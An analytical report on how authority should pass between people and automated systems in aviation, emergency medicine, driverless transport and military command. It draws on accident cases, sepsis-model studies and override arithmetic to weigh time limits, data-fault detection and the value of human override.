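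These experiments suggest that a state might remove people from a nuclear decision even when those people have enough time to make it. A rule that transfers authority only when the time margin is negative would prohibit this, but the state would have a strategic reason to ignore the rule. The experiments do not measure how long leaders need to decide, and survey responses are a weak guide to behaviour in a real crisis. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

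### Deliberate delay

Waiting for a human decision can be dangerous in combat. If one side can observe, decide and fire in 10 seconds and the other needs a minute, the faster side may destroy its opponent before the opponent has finished deciding. An enemy can also exploit a predictable delay. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes watch crews who recognise a suspicious manoeuvre but must wait minutes or hours for confirmation before treating it as hostile.

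Oktenli, who proposes the authority layers described earlier, accepts much of this. In his June 2026 Modern War Institute article, he rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because that would give the advantage to an enemy who doesn't. He would delay only high-stakes steps such as a strike. If a process takes 30 minutes from first detection to strike, a one-minute hold at the end lengthens it by only about 3%. The main drawback is that the attacker would lose every target visible for less than a minute, and the number of such targets depends on the kind of war.

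Others favour similar delays. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) suggests mandatory human review when a conflict is about to escalate, and structured delays for particularly risky decisions. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* accepts that involving people takes time but argues that they can use that time to judge proportionality and the risk to civilians.

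The best evidence for deliberate delay comes from implanted defibrillators, which monitor the heart and treat dangerous rhythms without anyone's approval. In a trial published by Moss and colleagues in 2012, 1,500 patients received devices with different settings. Under one setting, the device waited 60 seconds before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats per minute, compared with 2.5 seconds under the usual setting. It waited less at higher rates, where delay is more dangerous. The longer delays cut the rate of first unnecessary treatments by about three-quarters. Deaths also fell, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

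Waiting helped these patients because some fast rhythms stop by themselves, and the device could detect this during the delay. A commander who watches the same screen for another minute may learn nothing. A pause can also fail altogether, as it did for Patriot crews in Iraq. After the Tornado was lost, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered launchers to be made ready, apparently only as a preparation, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. The extra step gave no protection because the director did not know or remember what making the launchers ready would do.

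Another approach is to decide before time runs short. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already shaped the situation by then. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients choose their future medical treatment. Commanders would work through fast engagements in slowed-down simulations and authorise specific machine actions in advance. Like a patient's directive, a commander's may not fit circumstances that nobody foresaw.

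Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares two American operations against Iran. In June 2025, bombers struck nuclear sites after planners had spent years matching weapons to targets. In early 2026, a much larger campaign with AI support hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. One missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years old.

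Oktenli argues that the faster process never required anyone to check whether the data were still current. He acknowledges that a few fixed sites are easier to strike accurately than a long list, and that such mistakes also happened in older, slower campaigns. Two operations cannot show how much of the difference came from speed. But the Minab case does show that a delay has to include a check on the data. A required look at a recent image might have saved the school, while another minute with the old record would not have.

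### Physics, opponents and design

The right remedy for a shortage of time can depend on its cause. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish "inherent" scarcity, as in nuclear warning, from scarcity that an organisation induces. Inherent scarcity can come from physics or from an opponent. Physics sets how quickly an aircraft can climb or a brain without oxygen dies, and no change of policy will lengthen that time. An opponent can shorten the available time further by firing from closer or using a faster missile, so a margin measured last year may no longer hold.

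An organisation can itself create the shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigative reports on Israel's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. Managers could have allowed more time by assigning more reviewers or approving fewer targets, since a missile's flight time did not set the limit.

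The same arithmetic applies to a list of 1,000 targets in a day. Checking each for 20 minutes would take about 333 hours, which 14 people working at any one time could complete within 24 hours. The obstacle would be finding qualified staff and recent images, not human reaction time.

A shared architecture might move authority to the machine whenever a person has too little time to decide. That rule could treat a warship's crew under attack and an overworked target reviewer the same way, because both might be 10 seconds short. Giving the machine authority could save the ship. In the reviewer's case, it would remove the human check and reward the organisation for understaffing. The architecture would therefore need to record why time is short, and someone would have to decide which causes justify a transfer.

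Different measurements would settle the cases.

| Case | Main limit on time | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advisory | Physics | How late the slowest crews respond on ordinary flights |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Physics | Unnecessary pull-ups and missed crashes per flight hour |
| One pilot asleep in the cruise | Design | Performance after a sudden waking, with enough crews to detect rare failures |
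| Car takeover | Physics in an emergency, design otherwise | Time until the slowest drivers are driving safely |
| Public defibrillator | The rescuer's knowledge | Errors by the device and by trained rescuers on the same heart traces |
| Trauma recommendation | The patient's condition | Treatment errors when advice comes at different points in a resuscitation |
| Ship's missile defence | Physics and the opponent | Missiles stopped and friendly aircraft hit, with and without a human veto |
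| List of planned strikes | Mostly design | Wrong targets that reviewers catch in 20 seconds, 5 minutes and 20 minutes |
| Nuclear warning | Physics and the opponent | Minutes gained by faster detection, minus the extra minutes spent checking |

The test for planned strikes would be among the easiest to run. An armed force could add known mistakes to a practice target list, such as a barracks that has become a clinic, and compare how many its reviewers find with 20 seconds per target and with 20 minutes. Finding many more with the longer time would strongly support a longer review. If reviewers found no more, extra time would be of little use until they had better data to check against.

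## Whether the system can tell that its data are wrong

A shared architecture reduces a machine's authority when the estimated trustworthiness of its data falls. This protects people only if the estimate falls before the machine acts on bad data, and some bad data look normal. Supporters of a shared architecture therefore need a way to recognise bad data that works in a cockpit, a hospital, a car and an air-defence battery. Supporters of sector rules doubt that one exists, because a false airspeed has little in common with a false medical history. Those who would share only methods think sectors can borrow one another's checks without combining the results into a common score.

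### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Why it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | A sensor on an aircraft's nose freezes in place | The reading is still plausible |
| Missing or late data | An aircraft does not answer a request to identify itself | An enemy and a friend with a broken transponder both stay silent |
| Data unlike those used in training | A car has a pedestrian underneath it | The model still gives an answer, often a confident one |
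| Deliberate deception | Someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals | The deceiver chooses values that will pass the checks |

The right response depends on the fault. A computer can ignore a failed sensor and use another, or repeat a request when the reply is late. If an enemy is supplying false data, the computer may have to treat every source the enemy could have reached as unreliable. A trust score such as 0.5 doesn't show which response is needed.

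### Voting, and how two sensors can outvote a third

The most familiar check is to measure the same thing with several sensors. A computer compares the readings from three sensors and discards any that is too far from the others. If each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (10⁻³)² = 3 × 10⁻⁶. But if 5% of failures have a cause that affects all the sensors at once, such as ice, the chance that all three fail together is 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 17 times as high.

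On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. It had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines when the wing stalls. Two of the sensors froze during the climb at almost the same value, 4.2° and 4.6°, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

The flight computers compared each reading with the average of all three. Suppose the working sensor read 1.7°:

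average = (4.2 + 4.6 + 1.7) ÷ 3 = 3.5°

The frozen sensors are 0.7° and 1.1° from the average, and the working one, which reads 1.7°, is 1.8° from it. If the limit is 1.5°, the computer rejects the working sensor. The 1.7° reading and the limit are illustrative, but the A321's computers did reject the working sensor.

The aircraft was in trouble even before that, because its computers used only the first two sensors for their calculations as long as both passed the comparison. As the aircraft sped up, the angle that triggers its stall protection fell to 4.2°. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the frozen readings activated the protection, which pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then pulled it fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. The computers had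 rejected the correct sensor about a minute after the nose-down command began.

The pilots had to keep pulling for most of the next hour while they exchanged messages with technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested that, if necessary, the crew switch off the third air data unit, which had the correct reading. Doing this made no difference. After reviewing the values, the technicians realised that the two matching sensors might be frozen and suggested switching off one of their units instead. This disabled the stall protection, so the crew no longer had to hold the stick back.

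EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014) had already warned that blocked sensors could produce a nose-down command that a crew might be unable to counter even with the stick fully back. Airbus writes that the A321 flight was the only such event with that design of sensor cover in more than 300 million flight hours. That is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the 10⁻⁹ that aviation rules allow for a catastrophic failure, though a single event gives only a rough estimate and nobody was hurt. As an interim remedy, Airbus had crews switch off two of the three air data units, removing the system's authority by hand because it could not be relied on to detect the fault.

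The same kind of failure can also stop a protection from engaging. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan during a low-speed test, killing all seven people on board. Water had entered its sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the water froze in two of them at altitude. The stall protection the crew were testing did not engage. Oktenli's sensor-trust component, which checks for conflict between sensors, could have flagged the disagreement on either flight, but it would find no conflict if all three sensors froze at the same angle.

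### Checking a reading against physics

A computer can also check whether a reading fits everything else it measures. In still air, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. When the A321's captain took over, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 20 metres per second. At an assumed airspeed of 225 metres per second, its path pointed about 5.2° downwards:

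angle of attack ≈ −3.5° − (−5.2°) = 1.7°

Both frozen sensors' readings were far from this value, so the check could have shown that the lone sensor was right. A simpler check for movement might have worked earlier, because a healthy sensor moves slightly all the time and these two had stayed still for more than six minutes while the aircraft climbed and turned.

The calculation relies on airspeed, which may be wrong too. Physical laws are also much more useful for checking some data than others. They rule out a reading that shows an aircraft jumping a kilometre sideways in a second, but they cannot reveal that an allergy is missing from a patient's record.

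### Unfamiliar data and calibrated confidence

A learned model needs further checks because it produces an answer for almost any input. Out-of-distribution detection measures how far a new case is from the training data. Developers turn each training case into a set of numbers, record which combinations are common, and choose a distance beyond which the system treats a case as unfamiliar. The combinations matter because each number may be ordinary by itself. A pulse of 45 is normal for an athlete and a temperature of 39.5°C is normal for someone with flu, but the two rarely occur together.

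The chosen distance is a compromise between missed cases and false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary cases, an emergency department that sees 300 patients a day gets three false flags daily, and a car that checks its camera images ten times a second gets 360 an hour. The check can also flag correct data because the case is unusual, and miss wrong data that look ordinary, such as a blood test filed under the wrong patient's name.

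A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Developers test this by grouping past predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If only 700 out of 1,000 predictions made with 90% confidence were right, they can adjust the model to report 70% instead. The adjustment works only while new cases resemble the old ones, so it is least dependable when the data are unfamiliar or an adversary has chosen them.

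### The 737 MAX and Air France 447

In the 737 MAX crashes, the flight computer treated a false reading as valid and acted on it, whereas the computers on Air France 447 detected the bad data and handed control to pilots who did not know what had failed.

In its review of the redesigned 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) distinguishes a detected failure from "valid erroneous" data. A broken wire produces an electrical fault that the aircraft can detect, but a bent or badly calibrated sensor sends an electrically normal signal with the wrong value.

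KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 had an error of 21°, which the test after its installation had not revealed. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that MCAS's reliance on that one sensor was one of the nine contributing factors in KNKT's report. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display, so this crew did not have it.

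The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the evening before. That crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but did not mention this when they reported other malfunctions after landing, so the next morning's crew lacked the most useful information about the aircraft. Their displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. The controller said 900 feet, while the pilots' displays showed 790 and 1,040. Controllers' screens normally show the altitude that the aircraft transmits, so the answer was not an independent check.

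The redesigned software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. The 21° error on the Lion Air flight was almost four times that limit. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, so the remedy works only because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. If both sensors gave the same wrong angle, the comparison would not detect the error. The remaining protection would be the limits on how often and how far MCAS can act, which apply whether or not the error is detected.

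On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. According to the French accident investigators, the BEA, the computers detected the inconsistent speeds almost instantly and the autopilot disconnected. This gave the pilots control, much as a shared architecture might prescribe when data become less trustworthy. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

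The pilots received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. Their screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in a rapidly changing order. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but in that time the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up into a steep climb. The aircraft lost speed and left its safe flight envelope within the first minute.

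Other automatic functions added to the confusion. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and came back, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. On at least two occasions, the pilot reacted to the warning by pulling the nose up again.

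The BEA notes that even after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft would have held nearly level flight without any nose-up or nose-down input. An automatic fallback mode that held a safe nose angle and thrust for a minute could have given the pilots time to find the right procedure, though it would have had to work in turbulence.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. In the court's view, the companies remained responsible even though control had passed to the pilots.

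### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital software often has no second sensor to check its data against. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of an electronic record system that many US hospitals use. It estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from data such as laboratory results and medication.

Wong and colleagues tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised an alert in 843 of them, or 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays overall, so 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

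External tests of the first version of Epic's model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Performance also varies among record-based sepsis alerts more generally. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, notes that such alerts have caught from 10% to 100% of cases in emergency departments.

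Part of the explanation is that medical records reflect what clinicians already suspect. When a doctor orders tests or antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the order enters the record and may raise the software's score. The higher score then appears to support the doctor's suspicion but adds no independent evidence. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues found that the AUC fell to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had apparently recognised the illness.

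The meaning of accurate data can change too. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The blood tests and temperatures were probably as accurate as before, but many of the patients now had a disease absent from the sepsis model's training data. A check for unfamiliar cases might have revealed this, and a count of alerts per patient would have, but comparing one thermometer with another would not.

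The second version of Epic's sepsis model performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model produced many alerts, most of which were still false, and its performance varied a good deal between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. A trust threshold set carefully at one hospital might therefore fail at another, not only in a different field such as aviation.

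### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour and injuring her severely.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, reported in January 2024 that the taxi had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact. The woman's legs stayed in view of a side camera, but the software stopped tracking her as a person. The taxi stopped only when one wheel began to turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

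This could happen without any sensor failing, because the scene was unlike those the taxi's software handled well. Checking whether its reading of the scene was physically possible could have helped, since a pedestrian who was in front of the car a moment earlier cannot have vanished. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

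The taxi's fallback relied on the same mistaken assessment of the collision as its normal driving. Pulling over is dangerous if the vehicle has lost track of someone nearby. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision, so that they would stay still in a case like this one. Staying still requires much less data than pulling over, which makes it a better fallback when the data are in doubt.

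### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent matched the system's criteria for such a missile, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

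The inquiry thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes, and much of its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. The criteria for classifying an object as a missile covered many weapons from around the world, although Iraq had far fewer types. The system in effect treated the lack of an identification reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

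Even a very accurate classifier could have raised many false alarms in that airspace, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. The Epic model's alerts were mostly wrong partly for the same reason, since few patients have sepsis.

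On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The system had tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Additional radars normally make a track easier to check, but here they may have created the false one. Iraq had not deceived the system in either incident, but an enemy who knew how the system classified aircraft could have tried to, for instance by imitating a friendly aircraft's reply.

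### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation can affect all four sectors at once, since ambulance dispatchers also use satellite positions to find the nearest vehicle. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak signals, and a timing error of a millionth of a second corresponds to about 300 metres. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver usually loses its position and the fault is obvious. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver may keep reporting a wrong position.

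A receiver can use extra satellites to check their signals against one another, much like the A321's three sensors. Four satellites give a position, a fifth can reveal an inconsistency, and a sixth can help to identify the bad signal. This works well if one satellite fails, but a spoofer who imitates all of them consistently will pass the check.

An aircraft can also compare the satellite position with the position from its inertial system, which tracks movement from the aircraft's own accelerations and needs no outside signal. A sudden jump of 50 miles is easy to detect. But an inertial system may drift by about a nautical mile an hour, so a spoofer who shifts the position by half a mile an hour could stay within the expected error for a long time. On some aircraft the satellite position also corrects the inertial system, so spoofing can corrupt both.

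OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, reported in 2024 that the number of flights encountering spoofing rose from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day in August. Some crews received false warnings to pull up while cruising far above any terrain. Pilots who learn to ignore those warnings in one region may hesitate over a real one elsewhere. The affected area has also been hard to define. Norway and Finland asked EASA to extend its map of satellite-navigation disturbances to their northern regions because of several reports there. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) list that request among the actions closed in November 2025.

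The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025 after its reported positions jumped implausibly, and maritime analysts suspected spoofing. In Ukraine, Russian jamming reduced the success rate of American Excalibur guided shells from about 70% to 6%, according to testimony to the US Congress in 2024. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to counterfeit, but an enemy can still try to jam them.

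### Where independent evidence comes from

All of these checks need some evidence that is unaffected by the same fault, and the four sectors differ greatly in how easily they can get it.

| Sector | Independent evidence | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Duplicate sensors, inertial navigation, radar on the ground | Ice or a maintenance error that affects several sensors |
| Emergency medicine | A new measurement or examination, but often nothing for the patient's history | Copied records, or a patient who cannot speak |
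| Autonomous transport | Cameras, radar and laser sensors | A scene that the software misinterprets whichever sensor it uses |
| Military command | Several radars, identification signals, reports from other units | An enemy who jams or imitates them |

Aircraft designers can check one sensor against another placed elsewhere on the aircraft, but a hospital has no second medical history to check against the first. If three computer systems show the same penicillin allergy, two of them may have copied it from the other, and counting them as three sources would make an error look more certain. In war, agreement between sources can even be a bad sign, because an enemy may have arranged it.

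Handing the decision to a person does not by itself solve this problem, because the person may receive the same wrong information. The pilots of Air France 447 received faulty airspeed readings when they took control, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol based on the system's mistaken classification. A person helps most when they can get evidence the machine lacks. A nurse who doubts a low oxygen reading can look at the patient and move the clip to another finger. The technicians who helped the A321's crew had only the aircraft's readings, but they had time to examine them and did not have to fly the aircraft. When a system hands over a decision, it should therefore show which data it has rejected and what the person can check instead, although automation bias may still lead people to accept what the machine reports.

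### Testing a common measure of data trust

A data-trust score shared by all four sectors would have to mean the same thing in each. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that the inputs are accurate enough for the proposed action. Testers could then insert known faults into recorded flights, patient records, drives and air-defence exercises, and check whether the score falls in time. A fault that the system detects after the time margin has run out would count as missed.

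Showing a miss rate below about 1% takes some 300 inserted faults without a miss, as with the hospital cart's trial runs. Testing all four kinds of fault in all four sectors would take at least 16 × 300 = 4,800 faults. Many should be cases where most of the sources agree on the wrong value, since ordinary voting handles a single bad sensor well. In tests of deception, the attackers should know how the score works and be free to adapt, because randomly chosen faults would make the system look safer than it is.

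The developers would have to settle the method beforehand and change only its thresholds between sectors. Testers would also run each sector's best existing checks on the same cases and compare both false alarms and misses. If the common score performed as well as those checks in every sector, a shared architecture could reasonably use it. It seems more likely that the score would do well on failed sensors and late data but poorly on medical histories and deception. In that case, the sectors could share checks for the first two but would need their own for the rest.

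## Whether human override makes the outcome safer

No check on data catches every fault, so designers usually let a person override the machine as a further defence. Human override is the third point on which the three views lead to different designs. A shared architecture needs one rule for when an override should take effect. Supporters of sector rules expect the right rule to differ between a cockpit and an ambulance control room. Those who would share only methods want every sector to count good and bad overrides in the same way and then set its own rule.

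### Arguments for and against override

Human override can catch mistakes that designers did not foresee. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before its crash stopped MCAS although nobody had told them it existed. Stanislav Petrov rejected the false missile warning of 1983 partly because he thought a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, an assumption that was not built into the warning system.

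Override also keeps a person accountable. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) cites Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear navy and told Congress in 1961 that people who delegate responsibility still have it. Filler argues that the most pressing ethical danger of military AI is that commanders will use it as an excuse to give up that responsibility.

Opponents reply that override adds another source of error. If the machine is nearly always right, most disagreements will result from the person's mistakes, especially when that person is rushed or has stopped paying attention. Override can also make the machine itself less safe, because designers may leave out an automatic safeguard if they expect someone to be watching. That person may then take the blame for an accident they had little chance of preventing.

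### When override reduces harm

Both arguments can be correct, depending on the numbers. Override reduces harm when the machine errors that people correctly reverse, weighted by the harm each would have done, outweigh the correct decisions that people wrongly reverse, weighted in the same way:

e × r × H > (1 − e) × f × h

Here e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, r is the share of those errors that the person reverses, and f is the share of correct decisions that the person reverses. H is the harm from an uncorrected machine error, and h is the harm from a wrong reversal.

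Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and a person can override any of them. The person reverses 60% of the machine's errors and 3% of its correct decisions, and an uncorrected error does five times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

| | Machine wrong 2% of the time | Machine wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the person reverses | 120 | 30 |
| Correct decisions the person reverses | 294 | 299 |
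| Harm avoided | 120 × 5 = 600 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Harm added | 294 × 1 = 294 | 299 × 1 = 299 |
| Effect of override | 306 less harm | 149 more harm |

The person is equally good in both columns, but override helps with the weaker machine and does damage with the better one. Rearranging the condition shows why:

r ÷ f > ((1 − e) ÷ e) × (h ÷ H)

This person is 20 times as likely to reverse an error as a correct decision. For override to be worthwhile, that ratio has to exceed 49 ÷ 5 = 9.8 with the weaker machine and 199 ÷ 5 = 39.8 with the better one, so this person's override is worthwhile only with the weaker machine. As machines improve, people have to get better at telling errors from correct decisions for their override to remain worthwhile.

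An average error rate can mislead, though. A machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time overall might be wrong half the time in heavy icing, so override could help there and do harm everywhere else. The condition also leaves out any harm caused by delay while the person checks. A person looking at the same faulty data as the machine will tend to miss the errors that matter, which lowers r.

### The collision over Überlingen

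On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. According to the BFU's final report, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. About seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed this advice. The Tupolev's crew had already started down and continued descending, although the co-pilot twice pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb.

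The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, and told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right when it was on their left. He was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had removed a visual conflict warning from his radar display and cut off his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone.

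The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision, although it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The crew's simulators did not have TCAS, so they could not practise with it there. They also could not reliably judge the other aircraft's height by eye in darkness, with the two aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second. The BFU concluded that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

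TCAS also had a weakness. It could reverse its advice if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under strict conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet. The two aircraft were descending together and never met those conditions. TCAS instead told the Boeing to descend faster, which narrowed the gap. A later version, 7.1, detects more situations in which one crew is not complying.

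Under the rule adopted after the collision, pilots must follow the advisory over the controller's instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict, and is not responsible for separating the aircraft in the meantime. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) put the duty to follow advisories into EU law for larger aeroplanes. The rule takes away the controller's authority during the encounter and leaves the pilot a narrow override for dangers that TCAS cannot assess, such as a stall.

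Pilots often break the rule that they must follow resolution advisories (RAs) from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in radar recordings from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. According to the summary in *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski), pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way, and the rest fell in between. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

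Many of these failures were probably slow responses rather than deliberate overrides. The strictest test checked the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds, and a pilot in level flight who responded exactly as TCAS assumes would narrowly fail it. Results were much better at 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The study did not investigate their reasons, so it cannot show how often a crew had seen the other aircraft and had good cause to disregard the advisory.

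Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. By default, the pilot then only has to avoid interfering, which should help most in cases where pilots would otherwise respond slowly.

### Two conscious pilots and an automatic landing

Garmin's Emergency Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engines. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers. *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (AIN, 2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

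The pilots were conscious and could have cancelled the automated system. The operator said they left it engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could only leave the system fully in control or turn it off completely. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

According to the aviation news site The Air Current, Garmin and the FAA assumed during certification that the crew would be unable to fly. Autoland's safety case therefore did not cover a conscious crew's choice to leave the system engaged. Even a moderately reliable system is far better than no pilot, so Garmin could meet lower standards than those for an airliner's automatic landing system. If, for illustration, Autoland landed safely 99 times in 100, it would rescue almost every aircraft with an unconscious crew. But if a conscious crew in the same emergency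 could land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving Autoland engaged would make an accident ten times as likely. The pilots over Colorado may have judged correctly that their own chances were worse than usual, but one safe landing is not enough evidence to tell.

The all-or-nothing design also made Autoland harder for the pilots to supervise. According to The Air Current, they apparently could not change radio frequency without cancelling it. The flight manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would need to know before deciding how long to wait. Meanwhile, tower controllers were handling an aircraft that they believed could not use its radio.

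A shared architecture could improve on this by adding an authority state in which the machine flies, the pilots handle the radio and can choose another airport, and the broadcast describes the crew accurately. Garmin would have to test that state separately. The design would also have to prevent passengers from entering it by accident, since Garmin designed the controls partly to keep frightened passengers from interfering.

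### Alerts that emergency dispatchers could ignore

The Copenhagen trial of software that listens to emergency calls provides real data for a rough calculation of the override condition. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest. In one group the dispatcher saw an alert and could ignore it or send a full emergency response, while in the other the software suppressed the alert.

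The alerts made no clear difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gain, but a gain that large was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised more than 90% of arrests.

Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, so it was reasonable for a dispatcher to learn to doubt them. Correct alerts also looked the same as false ones.

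If dispatchers in both groups had received and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Letting dispatchers ignore alerts therefore does more good than harm only if a missed arrest is less than about 28 times as harmful as an unnecessary full response. In a city with ambulances to spare, a missed arrest is probably far worse than that, since the extra journeys would have raised the total by only 2.7%. In a city short of ambulances, each unnecessary journey could delay help for someone else, but Blomberg and colleagues did not measure that delay.

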